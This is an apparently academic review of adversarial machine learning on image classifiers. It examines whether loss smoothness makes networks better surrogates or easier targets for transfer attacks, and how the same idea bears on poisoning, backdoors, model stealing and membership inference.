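In a direct attack, the attacker follows the gradients of the same network whose decision boundary determines whether the attack succeeds. Researchers therefore can't tell from a direct attack whether a smooth network is easier to fool or only easier to search for adversarial examples. In a transfer attack, the attacker follows the gradients of one network, the surrogate, to attack another, the target, whose boundary determines success. Researchers can then change the smoothness of one network and keep the other fixed.

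### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived two measures of transfer from the linear estimate of the loss and added another for the surrogate. Let $\hat g$ be the surrogate's input gradient and $g$ the target's. A change of length $\varepsilon$ along $\hat g$ raises the target's loss by about

$$\Delta\ell\approx\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g\cdot g}{\|\hat g\|}=\varepsilon\,\|g\|\cos\phi$$

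where $\phi$ is the angle between the two gradients. The size of the target's gradient, $\|g\|$, limits the damage from any surrogate. The gradient alignment, $\cos\phi$, is the share of that damage that a particular surrogate achieves. With a budget of 0.1 and a target gradient of size 2, a direct attack raises the loss by 0.2, but a surrogate with an alignment of 0.25 raises it by only 0.05.

The measure for the surrogate is the variability of its loss landscape:

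$$V(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_D\big[\hat\ell^{\,2}\big]-\mathbb{E}_D\big[\hat\ell\,\big]^2$$

$V$ is the variance of the surrogate's loss $\hat\ell$ at one input when the attacker retrains the surrogate on different samples $D$ of the data. If $V$ is high, the peaks that an attack climbs are probably specific to one training sample, and a target trained on another sample won't share them. Unlike all the gradient variances discussed so far, $V$ is a variance of the loss itself. It doesn't measure curvature either, since a jagged loss has $V=0$ if retraining always reproduces it exactly.

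Demontis and colleagues tested the measures on the eights and nines in MNIST, training the target on 5,900 digits and the surrogate on 5,900 others. They compared strongly and weakly regularised versions of several classifiers, from linear ones to small neural networks, where regularisation is a penalty on complexity during training. The strongly regularised versions had smaller input gradients and resisted direct attacks better. They also had less variable losses and were better surrogates for attacking other classifiers on average, even when trained on a fifth of the data.

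Gradient size was a useful guide to vulnerability only among classifiers of the same kind. For example, a weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients of all but wasn't the most vulnerable. Gradient alignment was useful across different kinds of classifier, and it correlated with the fraction of a direct attack's damage that the transferred attack achieved. The main findings also held for classifiers that detect Android malware from 5,000 yes-or-no features.

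In the poisoning tests, the attacker used a surrogate to design harmful training examples, which made up to 20% of the training set. Targets with large gradients were again more vulnerable, but the best surrogates were usually those regularised to the same degree as the target. Low variability mattered less than alignment, and among support vector machines, the more variable ones made better surrogates. Demontis and colleagues suggest that the loss an attacker maximises in poisoning is already fairly stable for most classifiers. On a small set of face images, strongly and weakly regularised surrogates worked about equally well. All the surrogates were simpler classifiers, and neural networks served only as targets, so these results provide little evidence about whether a smooth neural network helps a poisoner.

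### Local noise in the surrogate's gradients

Regularisation changes gradient size, curvature and variability together, so it can't show which of these properties makes a network a good surrogate. Wu, Zhu and colleagues studied small-scale roughness in the surrogate's loss in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018). They argue that much of the gradient at a given image reflects local bumps that other networks don't have. An attacker who follows those bumps fools the surrogate without making progress against the target.

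To improve transfer, Wu and colleagues average the surrogate's gradient over slightly noisy copies of the picture. Suppose the gradient consists of a part of length 1 that other networks share and a perpendicular, local part of length 2. The cosine between the whole gradient and the shared part is then 0.45. If the local part varies independently between 16 noisy copies, averaging cuts its length to 0.5 and raises the cosine to 0.89. Wu and colleagues report that averaging improved transfer on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

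This experiment tests smoothness fairly directly, because averaging smooths the loss that the attacker climbs without changing the surrogate or the target. The attack improves even though the target is just as exposed as before. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021) uses the variance of gradients around a picture for the same purpose. The paper explicitly distinguishes this from variance across training examples, which Pang and colleagues measured.

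Wu and colleagues also found that deeper networks tend to make worse surrogates. In a one-step attack on MNIST, examples made on a network with two hidden layers fooled other networks 48–53% of the time, compared with 29–31% for examples made on a network with eight. The target's depth mattered much less, changing the success rate for any one surrogate by less than 5 percentage points. Pang and colleagues' account suggests that shallow networks have smoother losses. If they do, the smoother networks in this experiment were better surrogates but were hardly easier to attack than the deeper ones.

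### Skip connections

*Skip Connections Matter* (2020) reports that networks with skip connections make it easy to create adversarial examples that transfer well. The reason lies in how the gradient passes through them. A block with a skip connection turns its input $z$ into $z+f(z)$, where $f$ is the block's ordinary layers. For two blocks with a single value each, the gradient is multiplied by

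$$(1+f_1')(1+f_2')=1+f_1'+f_2'+f_1'f_2'$$

The 1 comes from the path that takes both skip connections, and the last term from the path through all the layers. The paper's attack multiplies each $f'$ by a factor below 1. With a factor of 0.5, the four terms have weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, so the paths through fewer layers get more weight.

In tests with 8 surrogates and 10 targets, this method transferred significantly better than existing attacks. To first order, the altered direction raises the surrogate's loss more slowly than the true gradient, so the gain can't come from a stronger attack on the surrogate. *Skip Connections Matter* attributes the gain to low-level information that different networks share. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from attacks built on ResNet-18 and tested on VGG19, which has no skip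 connections.

Both papers describe an advantage for an attacker who uses such a network as a surrogate. To see whether skip connections also make a network easier to attack, we can regroup Wu and colleagues' results for six ImageNet networks. Four have skip connections (two ResNets and two DenseNets), and two VGG networks do not. The table gives average success rates calculated from their figures, with a perturbation budget of 15 on the 0–255 scale.

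| Surrogate | Target | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet or DenseNet | VGG | 43% | 52% |
| ResNet or DenseNet | The other of the two families | 37% | 50% |
| VGG | ResNet or DenseNet | 21% | 17% |
| VGG | The other VGG | 60% | 91% |

Attacks from ResNets and DenseNets succeeded about as often against VGG as against each other, so there is no sign that networks with skip connections are easier to attack. Attacks from VGG on the other families were much less successful than attacks in the opposite direction. Gradient alignment can't explain that difference, because the cosine between two networks' gradients is the same whichever one is the surrogate. Either VGG is a poor surrogate or it is an unusually easy target.

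The effect of taking more steps suggests that VGG is at least partly a poor surrogate. More steps made its attacks much better against the other VGG but slightly worse against the ResNets and DenseNets. This would happen if the later steps followed features of the loss that only VGG networks share.

### When a smoother surrogate does worse

In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that adversarial training with a larger budget improves a surrogate only up to a point, because transfer depends on how well its gradients align with the target's as well as on smoothness. They measured smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged over pictures. As the training budget grew from zero, this eigenvalue fell quickly and transfer improved. At larger budgets, the surrogate gained little more smoothness, but its gradients kept becoming less aligned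 with the target's, and transfer got worse.

They then trained surrogates in other ways and used them to attack four ordinarily trained targets on each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table shows the attacks' success rates, averaged over the four targets.

| Training of the surrogate | CIFAR-10, budget 4 | CIFAR-10, budget 8 | ImageNette, budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
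| Ordinary | 55% | 81% | 27% |
| Mild label smoothing | 35% | 50% | 11% |
| Adversarial | 57% | 87% | 58% |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 60% | 95% | 68% |
| Sharpness-aware | 76% | 97% | 52% |
| Sharpness-aware, with a penalty on the Jacobian | 81% | 98% | 77% |

Label smoothing, which trains a network to give the correct class a probability somewhat below 1, is the clearest evidence that smoothness alone isn't enough to make attacks transfer. Surrogates trained this way had smoother losses than ordinary ones on both datasets, but their attacks transferred far less often. The average cosine between the surrogate's gradient and a VGG16 target's fell from 0.14 to 0.05. Zhang and colleagues suggest that changing the training data or labels teaches the surrogate a different task from the target's, so their gradients diverge.

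On CIFAR-10, penalizing the input gradient gave much smoother surrogates than sharpness-aware training, but sharpness-aware training gave better alignment, with a cosine of 0.20 compared with 0.14. Attacks from the better-aligned surrogate were more successful, by 16 points with a budget of 4 but by only 2 with a budget of 8. Sharpness-aware training smooths the loss in the weights, and it made the loss only a little smoother in the input. This is another reason to doubt that easy training alone makes a network much smoother for an attacker, as Pang and colleagues' theorem would require.

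The correlations follow the same pattern. When the budget for attacks on a ResNet-50 target increased from 4 to 16, the correlation between the surrogate's smoothness and its success rate rose from 0.54 to 0.75, while the correlation for alignment fell from 0.91 to 0.76. Together, smoothness and alignment accounted for 88–91% of the variation in success. Alignment describes how closely the surrogate's gradient matches the target's at the start of the attack, and smoothness determines how far from the original picture that gradient's direction stays useful. But the surrogates come from only a few training methods, so part of the correlation could reflect other effects of those methods.

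Zhang and colleagues also varied the target network, which better tests whether smooth networks are easier to attack. Examples made on an ordinary ResNet-18 fooled VGG16 networks trained with label smoothing or altered images 69–79% of the time. They fooled an adversarially trained VGG16 only 51% of the time, and 22% when it had trained with a larger perturbation budget. When the surrogate had the same adversarial training as the target, those two rates rose to 77% and 70%. Much of the smoother targets' apparent resistance to the ordinary surrogate therefore came from a mismatch between the two networks.

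### What the transfer bounds guarantee

In theory, smoothness has two apparently opposite effects on transfer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, proved a lower and an upper bound on the probability that an adversarial example made on one network fools another. The lower bound has the form $C-k\sqrt{1-S}$, where $S$ is the smallest cosine similarity between the two networks' gradients over all inputs. Smoother networks have a larger $C$ and a smaller $k$, which raises the guaranteed probability of transfer. Zhang and colleagues adapted this result to explain why attacks made on smooth surrogates transfer well.

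The guarantee is very weak in practice. If the attack succeeds on the surrogate with probability $p$, the guaranteed probability of transfer is at most $p\,(1-\sqrt{2-2S})$ under the approximation that Yang and colleagues use to interpret their limit. This is positive only when $S$ exceeds 0.5. The average cosine between the ordinary ResNet-18 and VGG16 was 0.14, so there is no guarantee for that pair, although most of the attacks transferred.

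The upper limit, in its form for untargeted attacks, is

$$\Pr(\text{both fooled})\le\frac{\xi_1+\xi_2}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+S_{\max}}{2}}\Big)-L\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are the two networks' average losses on unaltered pictures, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either network gives for any wrong class. $B$ is the largest gradient size, $L$ the smoothness constant and $S_{\max}$ the largest cosine between the gradients. The limit applies only when the denominator is positive.

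Suppose the average losses are both 0.05, $\ell_{\min}$ is 4.6, the budget is 1 and $B$ is 1.7. With $L=1$, the limit is 50% if the two gradients are identical and 14% if they are always perpendicular. With $L=1.5$, the limit is 51% even if they are always perpendicular. Perpendicular gradients therefore limit transfer much less when the networks are rough, because two networks can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere even though their decision boundaries run close together, for example if both boundaries zigzag.

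Much of this protection comes from smooth networks with small gradients being hard to fool by any method, whether or not the attack is transferred. An attack that works on neither network can't transfer. To fool a single network, an attack has to raise the loss for the correct class to at least the loss for some wrong class. Each of these losses can change by at most $\varepsilon B+L\varepsilon^2/2$, so the attack can succeed only on pictures whose original loss is at least $\ell_{\min}-2\varepsilon B-L\varepsilon^2$. With $L=1$ this threshold is 0.2, and if the average loss is 0.05, at most a quarter of pictures can have a loss that high.

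The two limits are therefore compatible. As with the basic inequality for a single network, greater smoothness raises the lower limit and reduces the upper one, and the size and alignment of the gradients determine where between them the result falls. The upper limit also requires both networks to be smooth and have small gradients. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, only the surrogate became smoother, which improved the attacks without making the target any safer.

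Yang and colleagues based a defence on the upper limit. They trained an ensemble of networks together, with one penalty for similar gradients and another for rough losses. The ensemble was more robust than six other kinds under eight white-box attacks, and both penalties contributed to its robustness.

### Learning rates and rough targets

Zimmer and Karame (2025) argue in *Tuning for Two Adversaries* that a rough target resists transferred attacks and a smooth one resists query-based attacks. They varied the target's smoothness by changing its training settings, mainly the learning rate. A lower learning rate increased the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, which means the loss was less smooth. It also reduced the typical cosine similarity between the target's gradient and that of a fixed surrogate from about 0.25 to nearly 0.

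The transferred attack used adversarial examples prepared on ten networks trained with default settings. The query-based attack was Square Attack with only 500 queries. Both had a perturbation budget of 8. The table gives accuracy for a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Learning rate | No attack | Transferred attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
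| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |

On ImageNet, lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under the transferred attack from 11% to 20%, but reduced accuracy under Square Attack from 34% to 12% and ordinary accuracy from 69% to 47%. The largest gain against transferred attacks, 64 points, came from a group of three CIFAR-10 networks trained on separate parts of the data.

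The results for Square Attack fit the view that smooth networks are safer. The attack doesn't use gradients, so more useful gradients can't explain its greater success against rough networks. Lower ordinary accuracy explains only part of the drop in accuracy under attack, because accuracy under attack also fell as a share of ordinary accuracy, from 27% at the highest rate in the table to 16% at the lowest.

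The results for transferred attacks are harder to attribute to roughness. Zimmer and Karame base their argument on the upper limit from Yang and colleagues, with separate constants for the two networks. But a rougher target has a larger $L$, which shrinks the denominator and raises the limit. Only a change in the other terms, such as the drop in alignment, could lower it. The surrogates also kept the default learning rate, so lowering the target's rate made the target less similar to them. An attacker could also train surrogates at the low rate, and the results for matched adversarial training suggest that this might recover much of the lost success.

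Their own comparison with adversarial training is evidence against roughness as a defence. The best settings they found for a single network gave 51% accuracy under the transferred attack and 30% under Square Attack. Adversarial training, which normally makes the loss smoother, gave 69% and 68%, with almost the same accuracy on unaltered inputs. A smooth target can therefore resist both kinds of attack, though adversarial training needs far more computation than changing a learning rate.

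### An exposed target or a better surrogate?

Most of this evidence supports the view that smoothness makes a network a better surrogate rather than an easier target. Averaging out local noise in the surrogate's gradients improves attacks even though the target is unchanged, and strongly regularised classifiers are both good surrogates and hard targets. In the exceptions, such as label smoothing, the surrogate's gradients point in different directions from the target's.

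The same distinction applies to Pang and colleagues' short PGD tests, in which each network was in effect its own surrogate, so the gradients were perfectly aligned. If the searched networks had smoother losses, the attack may have been more successful against them partly because they were better surrogates.

A transfer experiment on the seventeen networks could help separate the two roles. Researchers would make adversarial examples on every network and test them on all the others. The searched networks would be good surrogates if examples made on them succeeded unusually often whatever the target, and exposed targets if they were fooled unusually often whatever the surrogate. The analysis would have to allow for alignment, since searched networks resemble each other and attacks between them would probably transfer well for that reason alone.

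## Poisoning, backdoors, model stealing and membership inference

Pang and colleagues extend their explanation from evasion to the other four attacks. They argue that most attacks change an input or a network, and that the attacker has to estimate a gradient and follow it to choose a good change. Low gradient variance makes the estimate accurate, and a smooth loss keeps it useful over a longer step. If they are right, designs that are weak against one attack should be weak against the others, and a remedy for one weakness should help against all the attacks.

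The argument needs a different gradient for each attack, though, and sometimes the attacker doesn't use one at all.

| Attack | Gradient involved | Who computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion (PGD) | Loss with respect to the input | The attacker, exactly |
| Evasion (NES) | Loss with respect to the input | The attacker, from queries |
| Poisoning by random relabelling | Loss with respect to the weights | The victim, during training |
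| Backdoor (TrojanNN) | Chosen neurons with respect to the trigger, then loss with respect to the weights | The attacker |
| Functionality stealing | Loss of the copy with respect to the copy's weights | The attacker |
| Label-only membership inference | Direction of the decision boundary near the input | The attacker, from queries |

The general argument applies to attacks that search over inputs. Randomly relabeling training pictures involves no estimation, and copying a network doesn't require that network's gradient. Pang and colleagues offer separate mechanisms for these two attacks.

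### Poisoning and the convergence bound

They explain poisoning by how closely a network fits its training data. A smooth, low-variance network fits any data more easily, including wrong labels. They support this with a theorem from Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*. Suppose training starts from weights $\theta_0$ and takes $T$ steps, with learning rate $\alpha_t$ at step $t$. Then

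$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta_R)-\mathcal{L}(\theta^*)\big]\;\le\;\frac{\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|^2+\sigma^2\sum_{t}\alpha_t^2}{\sum_{t}\,(2\alpha_t-L\alpha_t^2)}$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the set of weights with the lowest training loss, and $\theta_R$ is the weights at a randomly chosen step. The left side is the expected gap between the training loss at $\theta_R$ and its minimum. On the right, $\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|^2$ is the squared distance from the starting weights to the best ones, and the variance limit $\sigma^2$ sets how much noise each step adds. The smoothness constant $L$ appears only in the denominator, which grows during training, but more slowly when $L$ is large.

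The poisoned networks trained for 50 epochs, or about 26,000 steps on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 96. Suppose the learning rate stays at 0.025 and the starting distance is 10.

| Variance limit σ² | Smoothness constant L | Limit on the excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.27 |

In this example, reducing the variance a hundredfold lowers the limit by more than half, while making the loss twenty times less smooth raises it by about a third. Smoothness has little effect here because the learning rate is fixed and small.

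Ghadimi and Lan prove this bound only for convex losses, which are shaped like a single bowl. Pang and colleagues leave out that condition, and a neural network's loss doesn't meet it. For other losses, Ghadimi and Lan bound only the size of the gradient at $\theta_R$, so the loss there may still be high. Shu and colleagues used this weaker result.

Even for a convex loss, the bound covers only the training loss, which combines right and wrong labels. A network that fits wrong labels quickly also fits right ones quickly, and the theorem doesn't cover accuracy on clean test pictures. The constants may also change when the labels do, as the gradient variance did in the earlier one-weight example.

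If 40% of CIFAR-10's labels are randomly changed to another class, 60% of cat pictures still have the label "cat", and each wrong class gets about 4%. A network that learned only the most common label for each kind of picture would lose no accuracy. A network can lose accuracy by memorising the wrong labels, or by learning the right pattern less well from noisier data. Pang and colleagues use memorisation to explain the losses of the searched networks and poorer learning to explain those of the deeper DARTS cells. Either explanation could be true, but they don't report how often each network reproduced the wrong training labels, which would distinguish the two.

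Evidence from sharpness-aware training, which flattens the loss in the weights, suggests the opposite. Kim, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization*, note that earlier researchers linked flat minima to robustness to noise. One of the papers they cite, by Foret and colleagues (2020), introduced the method and reports that it resists random label noise about as well as methods designed for that purpose. So a loss that is flat in the weights doesn't necessarily make a network more vulnerable to relabelling. But this flatness comes from the training method, so it's only indirect evidence about architectures that are smooth from the start.

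Poisoners who deliberately choose their examples use gradients, so the general argument could apply to them. But when Demontis and colleagues tested such attacks, the results pointed to gradient size rather than smoothness or variance across examples.

### Backdoors as evasion plus poisoning

Pang and colleagues infer the weakness to backdoors from the other two. A backdoor attacker changes the input, as in evasion, and the training, as in poisoning, so a network that is weak against both should be weak against backdoors. They omit the detailed analysis for lack of space. The attacker's aim is

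$$\min_{r,\,\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\lambda\,\ell(f_\theta(x+r),t)\big]$$

where $r$ is the trigger and $t$ is the class the attacker wants. The left-hand loss keeps ordinary pictures correctly classified, the right-hand loss sends pictures with the trigger to class $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In their main test, TrojanNN took 20 gradient steps to shape the trigger and targeted two neurons in the second-to-last layer.

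Gradient variance across examples has a more plausible role in backdoor attacks than in evasion, because one trigger has to work on every picture. If the best trigger for a cat is useless on a ship, no single trigger will work on both. The relevant quantity would be how much the gradient with respect to the trigger varies between pictures, but Pang and colleagues measured the variance of the parameter gradient. The parameter gradient matters when the attacker trains the weights, but such an attacker can compensate for a noisy gradient by taking more steps.

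Results for the deeper DARTS cells partly support the idea of a combined attack. The trigger succeeded less often, as evasion attacks did, but ordinary accuracy fell more, as it did under poisoning. Because deepening the cells had opposite effects on the two parts of the attack, weakness to backdoors can't come from one underlying property of the cell.

*Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022) tests architecture more directly. It describes EVAS, a method that searches for architectures an attacker can exploit. One experiment took an exploitable cell and tried every combination of 1 by 1 and 3 by 3 convolutions on the connections that already had convolutions. Attack success varied from about 50% to 90%, although the connections and the number of skip connections stayed the same. If operations matter as little for training speed here as in Shu and colleagues' experiments, trainability can't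 explain the 40-point range. The paper leaves the cause to later work.

*Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts* (2022) weakens the skip connections in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A block with input $z$ then outputs $f(z)+\gamma z$ instead of $f(z)+z$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The gradient that reaches earlier weights through the skip connection shrinks by the same factor. When all the skip connections were weakened during training, the network could still learn a backdoor through its other layers. According to the paper, existing attacks also work on VGG, which has no skip connections. A backdoor may therefore use skip connections in a network that has them, but removing them doesn't prevent backdoors.

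Comparing fixed and optimised triggers on the same networks would test the mechanism better. BadNet, an older attack, uses a fixed trigger, so it needs no gradient with respect to the input. If the gap between searched and hand-designed networks disappeared under BadNet, the cause would probably be how easily the attacker finds a good trigger. If it remained, the cause would more likely be how the networks fit the poisoned data.

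### Why a smooth network could be easier to copy

The proposed mechanism for functionality stealing relies on smoothness alone. Pang and colleagues argue that a network is hard to copy from a limited number of queries when its loss surface over the inputs is complicated. Their attack, Knockoff, favours queries that the target answers confidently, that cover many classes, and that the copy still answers differently from the target.

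The idea is sound for simple functions. Suppose the attacker copies a function of one variable by drawing straight lines between queries spaced $h$ apart. If the function is $L$-smooth, the copy's error is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{8}Lh^2$$

With $L=8$, a spacing of 0.1 guarantees an error of at most 0.01. With $L=800$, the same guarantee needs a spacing of 0.01 and about ten times as many queries. The smoothness that matters here is that of the network's answers, not its loss. The loss also depends on the true label, which the attacker doesn't need, and it can look flat around a picture that the network classifies confidently, even when the decision boundary is complicated elsewhere.

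The way they score a copy causes another problem. If the target's probabilities are $p_k$ and the copy's are $q_k$, then

$$-\sum_k p_k\log q_k \;=\; -\sum_k p_k\log p_k \;+\; \sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Only the last sum measures disagreement. The sum before it is the entropy of the target's answers, which is high when the target spreads its probability across classes. With two classes and a perfect copy, the score is 0.33 if the target always gives its top class a probability of 0.9, but 0.06 if it gives 0.99. That difference is nearly as large as the gap of 0.3 between searched and hand-designed networks on CIFAR-10. Networks trained for 600 passes usually give confident answers, so entropy probably explains only part of the gap. Subtracting the entropy from each score would show how much of the gap it explains.

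### Stealing and membership inference in ML-Doctor

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem in *ML-Doctor* by scoring a copy on agreement, the share of inputs for which it gives the same class as the target. They attacked five architectures (AlexNet, ResNet-18, VGG19, Xception and a simple convolutional network), each on four image datasets, so they can check whether stealing and membership inference succeed on the same networks, as we would expect if the two had a common cause.

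Liu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.82 between the success of membership inference and that of model stealing, so networks that leaked more about their training data were usually harder to copy. For a ResNet-18, agreement between the copy and the original was 0.927 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, but only 0.524 on STL10, a more complex set of photographs. One form of membership inference was 68% more successful on STL10 than on Fashion-MNIST. Liu and colleagues explain both results by overfitting. They argue that networks overfit more on complex data, which reveals their training examples, and that an attacker has trouble collecting equally complex data to train a copy. *Holistic risk assessment of inference attacks in machine learning* (Yang, 2022) also reports a negative correlation between the two attacks and identifies overfitting as an important influence.

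This correlation doesn't fully test the claim about architecture, because it mixes datasets. The following invented figures show how the pattern could reverse.

| Dataset and network | Membership accuracy | Agreement of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy data, network A | 52% | 0.90 |
| Easy data, network B | 55% | 0.93 |
| Hard data, network A | 80% | 0.50 |
| Hard data, network B | 85% | 0.55 |

On each dataset, network B is weaker against both attacks. The correlation across all four rows is still strongly negative because both networks leak more and are harder to copy when trained on the hard data. Pang and colleagues compared architectures trained on the same data and found that the searched networks were weaker against both attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues' result rules out a single cause that dominates in every setting, but correlations within each dataset would be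 a fairer test of their claim.

They also tested two defences, and neither worked against all the attacks. Differentially private training (DP-SGD) limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise to the gradient. It generally reduced membership inference without much loss of accuracy, but it wasn't effective against stealing or the other attacks they tried. Knowledge distillation, which trains a new network on the outputs of another, also reduced membership inference, though usually by less, and did little against the other attacks.

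### The search in label-only membership inference

Pang and colleagues' membership attack measures the distance to the decision boundary with HopSkipJump, which needs only the predicted class:

1. It finds a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between a picture in one class and a picture in another.
2. It queries random points nearby to estimate which way the boundary faces.
3. It moves in that direction and searches for the boundary again, now closer to the original picture.

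They suggest that low gradient variance improves the estimate and that smoothness makes the boundary easier to follow. As with NES, though, variance across training examples doesn't affect the estimate at one picture. They also write that training pictures tend to lie *below* a distance threshold, but training normally pushes them further from the boundary. Using the threshold that way would give scores below 0.5, and theirs are above 0.5, so the mistake is probably only in the text.

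A smooth boundary could still raise the attack's score without the network leaking more, by making distances to the boundary easier to measure. Suppose the distances of training and test pictures are both normally distributed, with averages 0.3 of a standard deviation apart. With exact distances, the area under the ROC curve is 0.58. If measurement errors have the same standard deviation as the distances themselves, it falls to 0.56. Better measurement alone could account for about half of the 0.04 gap between searched and hand-designed networks on CIFAR-10. An attack that used the network's confidence would not need to estimate these distances and would measure the leak more directly.

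### Overfitting and robust training

Overfitting is the obvious alternative explanation. A membership inference attack's advantage is the share of training pictures it labels as members minus the share of test pictures it labels as members, so random guessing has an advantage of zero. A simple attack labels every correctly classified picture as a member, and its advantage equals the gap between training and test accuracy.

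*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) uses this measure to test whether defences against evasion increase leakage. Its usual attack labels a picture as a member if the network gives the correct class a high enough probability. The paper also introduces an attack that checks this probability on an adversarial version of the picture.

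The table shows their results for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. The accuracy gaps and some of the advantages are calculated from their figures. "Penalty-based" adversarial training penalises large changes to the picture instead of setting a fixed budget for them.

| Training | Accuracy gap, ordinary pictures | Accuracy gap, adversarial examples | Advantage, ordinary pictures | Advantage, adversarial examples |
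|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.0 points | 0.0 points | 14.9% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 12.7 points | 49.5 points | 49.8% | 51.3% |
| Penalty-based | 9.9 points | 14.6 points | 34.3% | 28.5% |
| TRADES | 11.5 points | 29.6 points | 22.4% | 34.2% |

All three defences increased leakage. The largest advantage also rose on two other datasets, from 11.7% to 37.7% on Yale Face and from 14.2% to 29.0% on Fashion-MNIST. Models trained with three other defences, which have provable guarantees, also leaked more than ordinarily trained models.

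For PGD training, the gap between training and test accuracy on ordinary pictures explains only about a quarter of the membership leak, but the same gap on adversarial examples explains nearly all of it. The network resisted the attack on 96% of its training pictures and only 47% of test pictures. Song and colleagues observe that robust training makes predictions smooth around training examples, and that this smoothness carries over poorly to new ones. The difference in smoothness between training and test pictures, rather than smoothness itself, therefore reveals membership.

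Two networks can be about equally robust on test data and still leak different amounts about which examples they were trained on. The PGD and TRADES networks had almost the same accuracy on adversarial test examples, 46.6% and 46.5%, but the attacker's largest membership inference advantage was 51% against the PGD network and 34% against the TRADES network. The PGD network was much more robust on its training data, which gave the attacker a bigger gap between training and test robustness to exploit.

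These results are hard to reconcile with a single common cause. Adversarial training makes the loss smoother in the input and evasion attacks less successful, but it makes membership inference more successful. Pang and colleagues' mechanism predicts the increased leakage, but it would also predict easier evasion.

### Flat minima leak more despite better test accuracy

Overfitting doesn't explain every membership leak. In a later revision of their 2023 paper, Kim and colleagues compare ordinary training with sharpness-aware training, which usually gives better test accuracy. They trained 256 networks on random halves of each dataset and attacked one of them, using the rest to see how a network's output for an example changes when that example is in the training data. The table gives the results for LiRA, an attack that compares how likely the attacked network's output would be with and without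 the example in its training data. Purchase100 contains shopping records and Texas100 contains hospital records.

| Dataset | Test accuracy: ordinary | Test accuracy: sharpness-aware | Area under the ROC curve: ordinary | Area under the ROC curve: sharpness-aware | Members found: ordinary | Members found: sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 93.1% | 0.730 | 0.764 | 8.8% | 12.5% |
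| CIFAR-100 | 67.7% | 69.1% | 0.926 | 0.937 | 27.0% | 31.0% |
| Purchase100 | 76.5% | 77.4% | 0.689 | 0.702 | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Texas100 | 46.9% | 49.2% | 0.808 | 0.816 | 6.9% | 8.2% |

"Members found" is the share of training examples that the attack identifies when it wrongly flags only one in a thousand non-members. Sharpness-aware training did better on test data and leaked more on all four datasets. Simpler attacks, which set a threshold on the network's output, mostly showed the same pattern. The exceptions were small, such as one attack on Texas100 whose accuracy fell from 59.8% to 59.6%. Kim and colleagues found similar results with other architectures and other methods that seek flat minima.

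They attribute the leak partly to memorisation. An example's memorisation score is how much more often networks classify it correctly when it is in the training data than when it isn't. If 90% of networks trained with a picture get it right, and 40% of those trained without it do, the score is 0.5. On CIFAR-100, sharpness-aware training mainly raised the scores of examples in the middle of the range, such as clean but unusual pictures of tigers in water. It didn't produce a cluster of very high scores, which they would expect from memorised noise. Memorising rare examples helps networks classify similar test pictures, so test accuracy can rise along with leakage.

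The other part of their explanation is the variance of the network's outputs, not of its gradients. Sharpness-aware training gives fewer extremely confident answers on unseen examples, so fewer unseen examples look like training examples. Suppose members and non-members have normally distributed scores with averages 1 apart. If the standard deviation is 2 in both groups, the best threshold gives an advantage of 20%. Halving the standard deviation to 1 raises the advantage to 38%. Kim and colleagues prove that sharpness regularisation reduces output variance for linear models that fit their training data perfectly.

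This is the best independent support for the idea that smoothness makes membership inference easier. The smoothness is with respect to the weights, as Pang and colleagues' account of trainability requires. The attacks read confidences directly, so an easier boundary search can't explain the leak. But the mechanism differs from the one Pang and colleagues describe, and comparing two ways of training the same network doesn't show that one architecture leaks more than another.

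### Do the attacks rise and fall together?

If one cause explains the success of all the attacks, changing it should make them all more successful or all less successful. The table compares the effects of the changes discussed so far with that prediction. "Easier" means the attack became more successful, and a dash means the studies discussed gave no result for that attack.

| Change | Evasion | Poisoning or label noise | Stealing | Membership inference |
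|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper DARTS cells | Harder | Easier | Harder | Harder |
| Adversarial training | Harder | – | – | Easier |
| Sharpness-aware training | Harder | Harder | – | Easier |
| Adding batch normalisation | Easier | – | – | Easier |
| Differentially private training | – | – | About the same | Harder |

Vulnerability to evasion and vulnerability to membership inference change in the same direction when the cells get deeper or the network gains batch normalisation, but in opposite directions under adversarial and sharpness-aware training. Each change affects more than smoothness, so smoothness could still contribute to every attack. However, the table shows that weakness to one attack isn't a reliable sign of weakness to another.

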